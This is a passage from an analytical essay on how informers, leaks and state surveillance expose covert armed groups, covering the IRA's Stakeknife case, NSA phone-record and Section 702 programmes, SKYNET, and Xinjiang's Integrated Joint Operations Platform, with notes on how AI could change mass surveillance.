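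The people most at risk were those whom the Internal Security Unit suspected of informing. According to Operation Kenova's *Final Report*, a press summary of the findings, the files sent to prosecutors implicated Stakeknife in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The full report shows that in at least eight of the murders, he told his handlers before the killing that the unit was investigating a suspected informer, planning an abduction or already holding the victim.

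In one of these cases Special Branch knew when and where the IRA would abduct a man, judged that he would not be harmed and did not warn him. Security forces were watching the first house the IRA took him to, but their superiors called them off. Senior Special Branch officers later stopped murder detectives from searching the house. In another case Special Branch told the Irish police where a victim was, but the officers went to the wrong address and the IRA killed him the next day. The case summaries mention one person whom police rescued because of Stakeknife's information.

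Some in the security forces believed that Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher rejects this. He found that the Force Research Unit had credited informers with saving notional lives, for example by estimating how many people a captured weapon might have killed, even if the IRA might never have used it. He puts the number of identifiable people saved by Stakeknife's information between high single figures and low double figures. He thinks that keeping Stakeknife in place probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

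That estimate is incomplete. Boutcher's team reviewed about 90% of the surviving written reports attributed to Stakeknife, and those reports seldom record what anyone did with them. It is also hard to say how many people would have died if the army had never recruited him. The estimate counts only identifiable people, so it leaves out, for instance, anyone who might have died from a bomb that police prevented the IRA from making. But the number of lives lost is similarly uncertain, and the claim that he saved hundreds of lives had much less evidence behind it.

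Boutcher also gives a general reason to distrust such claims. When the authorities act on an informer's information, the group wonders how they knew. Boutcher thinks the authorities could act on his information only a handful of times before the group suspected him. If each use carried a 10% chance of exposing the informer, he would have about a 35% chance of remaining unexposed after ten uses and a 12% chance after twenty. So an informer can know about hundreds of threats while the authorities can safely act on only a few.

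Electronic surveillance has a milder version of this problem. People who work out that the authorities learned of a meeting from a tapped phone will stop using the phone, but no informer is killed. A watcher with thousands of independent sources could act more often, because losing some of them would matter less. The British had other informers and listening devices too, but the Force Research Unit regarded Stakeknife as too valuable to lose.

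His handlers also protected him from the law. Operation Kenova found that they twice took him on holiday by military aircraft while the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder, and that they coached him on what to say when the police arrested him. Prosecutors brought no charges on any of the inquiry's files. Some of the people the IRA killed as informers had never been informers. Boutcher traces some of the accusations to feuds, disputes over criminal activities and extramarital affairs.

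### Did infiltration force the IRA to stop?

The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997. William Matchett, a former Special Branch officer, argues in *Secret Victory* (2016) that police intelligence beat the IRA. A good deal of evidence supports him. In May 1987 soldiers who knew about a planned attack on the police station at Loughgall lay in wait and killed eight IRA men. That November the French authorities seized the *Eksund*, a ship carrying a huge load of Libyan weapons to the IRA. Ed Moloney, in *A Secret History of the IRA* (2002), suspects that someone senior betrayed the shipment. Police officers have also claimed that by the early 1990s they were stopping about four in five of the IRA's planned attacks in Belfast.

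On this view, the leaders turned to politics because their campaign no longer had much chance of success. Informers had made operations difficult and volunteers suspicious of one another. The volunteers were also getting older and were tired of prison.

The historian Thomas Leahy disagrees in *The Intelligence War against the IRA* (2020). He accepts that informers did serious damage in Belfast, but argues that the IRA was much harder to penetrate elsewhere. Rural units, especially in South Armagh, were close-knit and cautious, and the units in England were small and isolated. An informer in Belfast's Internal Security Unit could tell the British little about many of them. Leahy thinks the main reasons for the ceasefire were political. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, could not win enough votes while the violence continued, and the British government had become willing to include it in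 negotiations. He attributes that willingness partly to the IRA's persistence.

Leahy's strongest evidence that informers had not disabled the IRA is that it kept bombing English cities in the 1990s. It bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993. It ended its ceasefire in February 1996 with a large bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people, and in June another bomb devastated the centre of Manchester. The number of people it killed each year had fallen a long way since 1972, but much of that fall came before the army recruited Stakeknife.

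The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because infiltration can stop most of a group's attacks without ending the group. If the police foil four attacks in five, a group that makes five attempts has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, provided failed attempts do not put the attackers in prison. The IRA needed to keep up pressure for decades, so an 80% failure rate might have been a good reason to negotiate. That rate would matter much less to a group that needed only one success.

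Historians may never settle how much weight the leaders gave to informers, since the leaders had reasons not to admit that infiltration had beaten them, and their opponents had reasons to take the credit. But even if Matchett is right, infiltration took about two decades to bring the IRA to a ceasefire, and the British government also deployed tens of thousands of soldiers and police officers and eventually offered talks.

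### Secrecy against coordination

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why large covert organisations are so exposed. Leaders need violence to serve a political aim, but the people who carry it out often want more violence, different targets or some of the money. To control them, leaders give orders, ask for reports, keep accounts and punish disobedience. This creates messages and records that the authorities can find. If leaders cut back on communication, they become safer but lose control, and members may commit attacks that alienate supporters or steal funds.

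The Internal Security Unit fits his argument well. The IRA needed discipline, and discipline required a body that could question members of any cell.

Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers turned the trade-off into a mathematical model in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2009). They treat a group as *n* people joined by *m* links. Suppose the authorities catch one member at random, and each of that person's links leads them to another member with probability *q*. Secrecy *S* is the average share of the group that stays hidden. Efficiency *I* measures how directly members can communicate, where *T* is the sum of the shortest distances from every member to every other:

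$$S = 1-\frac{1}{n}-\frac{2qm}{n^2}, \qquad I=\frac{n(n-1)}{T}$$

The best structure in this model has the highest product of *S* and *I*. In a group of five where everyone talks to everyone, there are ten links and efficiency is 1. If all communication runs through one person, there are four links, but most messages take two steps and efficiency falls to 0.625. When the authorities rarely detect links (*q* = 0.1), the fully connected group scores 0.72 and the centralised one 0.48. When they usually detect them (*q* = 0.9), the scores are 0.08 and 0.32. The centralised group does better whenever *q* is above one half.

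Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers then consider a case in which the authorities are more likely to find people central to the flow of information. In that case, the best structures look more like cells, and the IRA moved roughly in that direction after 1977.

In the model, surveillance can weaken a group without finding anyone. As detection improves, members have to communicate less, and the group becomes slower or more dependent on a few people. This form of suppression is easy to overlook because it produces no arrests. But the model is simple. It assumes that a group values efficiency and secrecy in a fixed way, and it does not account for how much coordination a particular plan needs.

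Shapiro's dilemma may matter very little for the smallest groups. Mundlos, Böhnhardt and Zschäpe lived together, agreed on their aims and had no subordinates to supervise, so they largely escaped it. They could shoot people and rob banks, but they were too few to keep up a campaign like the IRA's, with its imported weapons and truck bombs. The need for many people has been an important limit on what covert groups can do, and it would weaken if technology let a few people do the work of hundreds.

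### The chance that a secret leaks

Larger groups also have more people who might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. He wanted to show that famous conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would have required impossible numbers of people to keep quiet. His formula for the chance that a secret has leaked after *t* years is

$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\,\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

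where *N* is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year. The expression (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that nobody does so in a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does, which Grimes then treats as a constant yearly rate of leaks.

He estimated *p* from exposed scandals, including PRISM, a secret American programme for collecting internet data, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. For PRISM he assumed that 30,000 people knew and that the secret had an even chance of lasting the roughly six years it did. That gives a *p* of about four in a million. For a scandal over flawed forensic work at the FBI, where about 500 people knew and the secret lasted a similar time, *p* is 245 in a million.

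The table applies both rates over 27 years to a group of 20, about the size of 17 November, and to a group of 1,000.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (PRISM) | 0.2% | 10% |
| 245 in a million (FBI laboratory) | 12% | 99.7% |

A group of 20 would probably keep its secret at either rate, but whether a group of 1,000 would do so depends almost entirely on which scandal the rate was taken from. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, yet at his lower rate a group of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of staying secret for 27 years.

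His results for much bigger secrets look more decisive. According to the figures quoted in Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a Moon hoax would have come out within 3.7 years, assuming 411,000 people were involved.

Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agrees that secrets are harder to keep with more people and more time, but endorses the journalist Martin Robbins's complaint that a basic mathematical error spoils the paper's model. In some of the original graphs, where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die, the chance that the secret has already leaked falls over time, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. The journal later published a correction. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they keep the number of people constant.

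The formula also caps the yearly rate in the exponent at 1, however many people know the secret, so even a conspiracy of a million people would have at least a 37% chance of lasting its first year. For 20 people, the cap makes almost no difference.

The estimates of *p* are a more serious weakness. They may be too high because they come only from secrets that leaked, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. But 30,000 was roughly the National Security Agency's whole workforce, and most employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 knew, the leak rate per person was about 30 times higher than estimated.

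Members of armed groups that the police are hunting also face different pressures than government officials do. Interrogation, offers of money and the chance of a lighter sentence encourage them to talk. But many are relatives or old friends, they may go to prison for murder if they confess, and IRA members knew that informers were shot. It is hard to say which pressures are stronger, and this probably varies from group to group. The formula also assumes that people leak independently, whereas one arrest can lead to several confessions, as it did in Greece.

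Leaks affected these groups differently from a secret government programme such as PRISM, which was no longer secret once newspapers had described it. The IRA kept fighting despite decades of leaks. Szczepanski's report about the three German fugitives was also a leak, and it reached three intelligence offices, but the fugitives remained free for another 13 years.

17 November and the National Socialist Underground were finally exposed by their own operations, not by leaks. One of 17 November's 103 known operations led to its discovery, and one of the National Socialist Underground's 28 murders, bombings and robberies led to its own. That suggests a risk of exposure of very roughly 1% to 4% per operation. The estimate is probably too low for armed groups in general, because groups exposed by their first attack rarely become well known.

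A group runs this risk with every attack, so one that plans a single attack runs it only once. The authorities can prevent that attack only if they notice the preparations.

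## American bulk data collection and the search for terrorist plots

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government tried to detect terrorist plots by collecting the whole population's telephone records in bulk, rather than those of named suspects. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, ran the programme in secret until June 2013, when the *Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, one of the agency's contractors. Members of Congress and the president then asked an independent agency with access to classified files to review the programme, and the resulting public evaluation was more thorough than most surveillance programmes have had.

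### Searching outward from one number

From 2006 the programme relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. Some telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record showed the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what was said.

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the NSA said it ran only subject-based searches on this data. An analyst started from a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The software returned every number linked to the seed by a chain of up to three contacts.

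If each number has 75 new contacts, a three-step search from a single seed reaches 75 numbers, then 5,625, then more than 420,000. The NSA searched from nearly 300 seeds in 2012, which the Board estimated would produce records involving over 120 million numbers. Overlapping contacts would lower that figure, but it still supports Harper's warning that suspicion spreads quickly along links. Analysts could then search these results for a number they had no reason to suspect, and could apply other methods to the results. A search that began with one suspect could therefore produce enough data for pattern-based searches.

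### What the phone records contributed

After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counter-terrorism cases in which the phone records or a second programme, described below, had helped. The phone records played a part in twelve. The Board reviewed all twelve and sorted them by what the records had added, counting some cases more than once. In five, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven, they added details about people the FBI already knew about, though the FBI had nearly always learned the same details in another way. In four, they provided quick leads during an urgent investigation, but none of those leads helped stop an attack.

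The Board found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a number in Somalia linked to the armed group al-Shabaab and found an indirect connection to Moalin's telephone in San Diego. A court convicted him and three other men in 2013 of sending money to the group. The FBI had investigated Moalin before and closed the case, and his number had already come up in other investigations.

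Supporters of the programme relied heavily on a case from before it existed. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2013 that the programme might have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker whom one FBI agent was looking for in August 2001. Al-Mihdhar had telephoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA was already intercepting calls to that house, so it only needed to trace the calls to one number, which does not require collecting everybody's phone records.

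Ruling out American contacts has some value, because it lets investigators work on something else. But three of the Board's five members thought the benefits were too small to justify a database that could reveal anyone's private associations and might discourage people from calling journalists or advocacy groups. They also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and they recommended ending it. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed that recommendation.

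Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could follow links for only two steps. The NSA shut down this version in 2019. A later review by the same Board found that it had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

This is strong evidence that adding everyone's call records to ordinary police work achieved little. It is weaker evidence about surveillance by AI, because the NSA's records did not include what people said on the calls. A plotter who never called anyone close to a known suspect would not have appeared in the results, and one who did would have been hard to distinguish from an innocent contact, such as a cousin or a customer.

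### Section 702

The second programme produced better results. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the NSA choose individual foreigners abroad and obtain their emails and calls from American companies. The NSA does not need a warrant for each person, and they do not have to be suspected of anything, as long as it expects them to communicate useful foreign intelligence. By 2011 it was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, and in 2013 it monitored 89,138 people.

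In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that surveillance under Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown plotters or plots in about 30 cases and had supported existing investigations in about 20 more. These cases led to well over a hundred arrests. Most of the cases involved only people and plots outside the United States.

One case allows a direct comparison of the two programmes. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email account of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States sent the courier an urgent, coded question about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York, where he and several associates planned to bomb the subway. Investigators questioned an imam about Zazi, and the imam warned him. Zazi abandoned the plan and flew home.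 Police then found bomb components in Queens and arrested him. The Board thought the attack might have succeeded if the NSA had not intercepted the emails. The phone records provided one previously unknown number, which belonged to an associate the FBI had already identified.

Civil liberties groups often cite this contrast as proof that watching chosen people works better than bulk collection. They may be right, but the ability to read messages could matter more. Both kinds of search started from known suspects, and only Section 702 let analysts read what people wrote. The Board's findings cannot show what a system that read everyone's messages would have found. They also come largely from cases that the intelligence agencies chose, and nobody knows how many plots Section 702 missed.

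Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had approved it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he feared that companies would start refusing to comply.

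Members of the congressional intelligence committees say that about 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Most opponents would let the monitoring of foreigners continue, but want the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans who wrote to those foreigners. Supporters hoped to avoid that fight by adding the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) criticised this plan in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. Congress had not renewed Section 702 when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared in early December.

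### SKYNET

In Pakistan, the NSA tried a pattern-based search of telephone records called SKYNET. The news site The Intercept published slides about the project in 2015. The NSA wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders by looking for phones that behaved like those of known couriers. According to the NSA's *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, the search covered about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan and did not follow links from known suspects.

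The engineers had seven examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card that a known courier had used. For every phone they calculated properties such as how many different masts it had connected to, which indicates how much its owner travelled. The full system used more than 80 such properties, according to Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of an Ars Technica article.

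The engineers then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of tests, such as whether a phone connected to more than a certain number of masts, and the trees' combined votes give the phone a score. To test the forest, the engineers left out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained it on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the omitted pair scored. They assumed that all the phones in the random sample belonged to innocent people.

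With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. The engineers then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%. They also counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring.

| Training examples | False-positive rate | Innocent phones flagged out of 55 million | Phones in the top 100 already monitored |
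|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known courier pairs | 0.18% | about 99,000 | 1 |
| The same, plus phones from reports | 0.008% | about 4,400 | 6 |

Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the better version would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 others, a precision of about 1%. That would be a terrible basis for killing anyone, but about 6,000 times better than choosing phones at random, and a large intelligence service could investigate 4,400 phones. If the error rates were right, the program might have been useful as the first of several stages.

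There are good reasons to doubt those rates. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group points out that the test used few known terrorists. Finding about half of seven phones is compatible with a true detection rate from under 20% to over 80%. If one courier had used two of the phones, training on one would have made the other easier to find. The engineers also chose the extra examples partly because their travel looked "interesting", so the forest may have learned the engineers' idea of how a courier moves.

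One of the phones with the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Gorilla Radio Blog calls him the highest-rated target. He interviewed militants for his work, which meant travelling to see them and keeping in touch with people who knew them. Softpedia's *NSA experiment tracks over 55 million phones* reports that the NSA listed him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. His case exposes a flaw in the last column of the table. The count measures agreement with earlier suspicions, whether or not those were correct, so an innocent man's high score would be recorded as a success if analysts were already monitoring him.

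It is not publicly known whether anyone acted on SKYNET's scores. Some headlines suggested that the program had led to thousands of deaths in drone strikes, but the slides describe its results as preliminary, and SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* was sceptical. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, did say in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata, the kind of records SKYNET used. He may have meant finding known people through their phones rather than killing unknown people because of their scores.

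### How plots came to light

President Obama said that the surveillance programmes averted at least 50 threats. In January 2014 Cahall, Bergen and Schneider tested such claims against 225 terrorism cases since September 2001 in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a review for the think tank New America. Telephone records played a notable role in 1.8% of the cases (about four), according to SC Magazine's *Study NSA surveillance programs have done little to stop terrorism*. All NSA programmes together started 7.5% of the investigations (about 17). Most investigations began with informers, tips from local communities or other intelligence operations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*.

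Lawfare, a national security site, called the review "fatally flawed". The review was limited in part because public records do not always show how a case began, especially when it began with secret surveillance. It also covered people who were American or whom the United States had charged or killed, whereas most of the Section 702 successes were abroad.

*Building on Clues* (Kevin Strom and colleagues, 2010) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, including some that succeeded. Observations by police or members of the public had exposed more than 80% of the foiled plots. Some people reported a plot directly, while others noticed suspicious activity such as paramilitary training or someone photographing a possible target. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl studied 176 failed plots and concluded that attacks are usually stopped by precise information about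 particular people, often from an informer, an undercover officer or a tip, and rarely by broad strategic warnings.

These studies may overstate how dangerous the foiled plots were. In many American cases an undercover agent or informer supplied the suspect with a fake bomb, and it is hard to know whether the suspect could have obtained a real one. The studies also reflect the methods available at the time, when nobody could read everyone's messages and so no plot could be discovered that way.

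Cahall and colleagues thought the main problem was that agencies failed to understand and share the information they already had. They cite David Coleman Headley, the Chicago man who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and the two hijackers who were known to be in the United States. Like the German neo-Nazi murders, these cases suggest that software might do more good by connecting existing leads than by collecting more data.

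### Estimating the plots nobody has found

Counts of foiled plots and attacks leave out the plots still in progress. *Terror Queues* (2010), by the Yale operations researcher Edward Kaplan, offered a way to estimate their number using the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model, new plots join a hidden queue and leave it when investigators detect them or when the plotters attack.

Suppose that *α* new plots begin each year. Each undetected plot has a yearly rate *μ* of becoming an attack and a yearly rate *δ* of being detected. Once arrivals and departures balance, the average number of undetected plots *U* and the share that investigators detect are

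$$U=\frac{\alpha}{\mu+\delta}, \qquad \text{share detected}=\frac{\delta}{\mu+\delta}$$

Suppose six plots begin in a country each year. A plot takes a year on average to become an attack if nobody finds it (*μ* = 1), and the detection rate is two per plot per year (*δ* = 2). Then, on average, two undetected plots exist at any time, investigators detect four plots a year, and two end in attacks. An outsider who knew only that two attacks happened each year and that plots took a year to prepare could multiply the two numbers and infer that two plots were hidden.

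If the plotters need only a month (*μ* = 12), the same investigators detect 14% of plots instead of 67%, and more than five of the six plots end in attacks. To get back to 67%, investigators would have to find plots at a rate of 24 a year, or within about two weeks on average if the plotters did not attack first. Even a service that is good at finding elaborate plots will therefore find it hard to stop simple attacks by people who prepare quickly.

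In Kaplan's full model, investigators following a detected plot cannot look for new ones. Suppose the country has 12 teams, each free team adds 0.2 to the detection rate, and each detected plot occupies one team for six months. On average, two teams are busy and ten are searching, which gives the detection rate of two used above. If software followed all the detected plots, all 12 teams could search, but attacks would fall only from 2 a year to about 1.8.

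This example leaves out false leads, which take up a lot of investigators' time in practice, so the real benefit of automating the work could be much larger. The model also treats all plots as equally easy to find, but the hidden ones are probably harder to detect than those already found, and some plotters give up without anyone knowing.

### People who act alone

Most terrorist attacks in rich Western countries are now fast, simple and carried out by one person. The *Global Terrorism Index 2025*, from the Institute for Economics and Peace, attributes 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years to lone attackers. Investigators seldom find lone attackers by following links from known suspects.

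But lone terrorists often tell someone beforehand. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, covers 119 lone terrorists, including a few who acted in pairs or with support from a larger group. In 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends of an intention to do something connected with terrorism. The US Secret Service examined 173 mass attacks that took place in public between 2016 and 2020, most of which were not terrorism. Nearly two thirds of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways so worrying that the agency's researchers thought someone should have responded at once. In about a fifth of cases, nobody passed the concerns on to anyone in a position to respond.

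Software could help if people say these things in writing, but if they tell a brother in person, the police depend on him to report it. These figures also don't show how many people make similar remarks and never hurt anyone. There are probably a great many of them, and the rare-event arithmetic applies to them too.

Some attackers reveal their intentions too late. On 1 January 2025 Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a rented truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. During the drive to the city he had posted five videos on Facebook in which he declared support for the Islamic State, the first less than two hours before the attack. A language model could have flagged that video within seconds, but the police would still have had to find the truck. Jabbar had rented the truck and prepared homemade bombs before that night, so a system that combined all his records might have flagged him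 earlier. It would also have flagged many people who rented trucks and bought tools for ordinary reasons.

### What AI changes

Language models help most with data that contains words. Analysts have far too many messages collected under Section 702 to read them all, so they look them up by address or search for particular terms. A model could read every message in the database and might recognise a disguised question about explosives that contained none of those terms. It could not read a message between two Americans that the NSA had never collected. The gain is smaller for plain call records, because a better classifier would still have too few known couriers to learn from, as SKYNET did.

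No public study appears to show how many plots, if any, language models have found for American agencies. AI's effect on the cost of surveillance is clearer. A coalition of civil liberties groups warned in a November 2026 letter, quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, that AI had made it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale. The letter lists past abuses of Section 702, including searches for protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials had to decide to run each of those searches, whereas an automated system could examine everyone by default.

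American law does not deal well with AI that searches messages without a named target. The March 2026 court ruling that extended Section 702 collection remains secret, but press reports say it criticised filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. According to IBTimes UK, the court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search of that person. It is less clear how that rule would apply to a model that reads all the messages and reports only the few it finds suspicious.

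The government can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies have continued to buy similar information from commercial data brokers without a warrant. The 2015 law that stopped the NSA's bulk collection of phone records does not prevent these purchases. A bill that would require probable cause before federal law enforcement accesses Americans' private digital data has been in a House committee since April.

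Government purchases of data became an issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. The two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance", since much of what Amodei described is legal and a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

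## Predictive policing in Xinjiang and the rest of China

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west, and since late 2016 they have been under what is probably the most intensive surveillance in the world. The Chinese authorities locked up a large share of the people their software flagged. They also collected much more data than the American agencies, which gathered a whole population's call records but left most of those people alone.

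### From data to detention

The main software in this effort is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the state-owned military contractor CETC built for the Xinjiang authorities. Outsiders know about it mainly from the mobile app that officers used to communicate with it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it, and published the results in 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

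The platform collected data from cameras with facial recognition, devices that identify nearby phones, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. From 2014 the authorities also sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, and the app prompted officials to enter details such as height, blood type, car colour, religion and relatives. The system linked all this to each person's national identity number.

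The software then looked for irregularities. Much of it seems to have run on simple "if A, then B" rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform sent an officer to investigate. Other rules flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, left their home district without permission, stayed abroad too long or carried a phone registered to someone else. The app listed 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and treated avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

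These rules amounted to a pattern-based search of the whole population. The platform also followed links between people, and could send officers to question someone merely because a relative had a new phone number.

Each alert became a task for a local officer, who questioned the person and often searched their phone. The officer then chose an explanation from a menu and recorded whether the police should investigate further. Officials used this record and other information to decide whom to send to a "political education" camp. Courts and prosecutors do not appear to have taken part in these decisions. At checkpoints, the app could show officers an instruction to collect information from someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

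Some of the rules might have caught a real plotter. For example, when a household used too much electricity, the officer could record that someone there owned power tools with no reasonable domestic use, a possible sign of weapon-making. But officers often had nothing beyond the flag to distinguish a plotter from anyone else. In one case, police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who lived abroad and was visiting Xinjiang. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and his wife sent him the receipt the police wanted. The police took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

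Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse even these people of committing, planning or supporting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. Other grounds included studying the Quran without permission and, according to ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology, confidential documents show*, being born after the 1980s.

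### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked Chinese documents, including four bulletins about the platform. The Chinese government called the documents fabrications. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched the official templates exactly.

The most revealing of them is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week, the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people.

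| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |

These figures leave 419 people unaccounted for. Officials locked up two thirds of the people on the list, and in Hotan prefecture they locked up 92%. At that pace they would have sent more than 800,000 people a year to the camps from southern Xinjiang alone, though it is unclear how typical the week was.

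Taipale's defence of mass screening relies on later stages to clear most of the innocent people whom the first test flags. In Xinjiang, officers' visits were that later stage, but the bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared.

The 5,508 people whom officials could not detain are especially relevant to covert groups. Some were students or public employees, whom the bulletin calls difficult to handle, and others had moved away. But officials also complained of phones registered under false names, people using someone else's documents, and identity cards still in use after the owner's death. Anyone deliberately hiding would probably have been among these cases, so the search worked best on people who had made no effort to hide. An Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command bulletin, *No. 9* (2017), lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts at least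 three times with the same identity card. They may have been trying to avoid surveillance, but using their own identity card each time was a poor way to do it.

Another bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *No. 20* (2017), concerns Kuai Ya, a popular app for sharing files directly between phones. The authorities said terrorists and extremists used it to spread violent videos. Analysts found 1,869,310 Uyghur users and narrowed them down to 40,557 who had "harmful tags", such as a link to an unauthorised imam. Only 32 people were listed as having joined terrorist organisations. Local officials had orders to investigate the 40,557 one by one, report back within three days, and put anyone they could not clear of suspicion in "concentrated training".

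Officials could not rule out much in three days. An official who helped run the system told Human Rights Watch that local quotas later led officers to arrest people "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. By mid-2018 the tired officials were making the opposite mistake. They asked leading questions, such as whether a villager had just been working in the fields, and recorded that everything was fine if the villager agreed, so a real plotter could pass a check by saying yes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including this one, and concludes that weak compliance by users can make human oversight worthless.

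### Whether the system ended the attacks

The Chinese government credits its measures with ending terrorism in Xinjiang. In a November 2019 statement to the *Guardian*, which ICIJ quotes, its London embassy said that thousands of terrorist incidents had occurred between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the previous three years. The embassy described the camps as vocational training centres where "trainees" learned Mandarin and job skills.

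The claim of three years without an incident is wrong by the government's own account. Officials had reported an attack on a party office in Karakax county in December 2016 and a stabbing in Pishan county in February 2017 that killed five people. But no later attack in Xinjiang appears to have become public.

| Period | Reported violence | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nearly 200 people died in riots in Urumqi, the regional capital | Arrests and trials |
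| 2013 to 2015 | Attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Xinjiang killed more than 100 people, not counting the attackers | Arrests and small re-education programmes |
| 2016 to February 2017 | A few small attacks | The platform came into use |
| From March 2017 | No publicly known attacks | The camps held up to a million people, or more by a UN estimate of 2018 |

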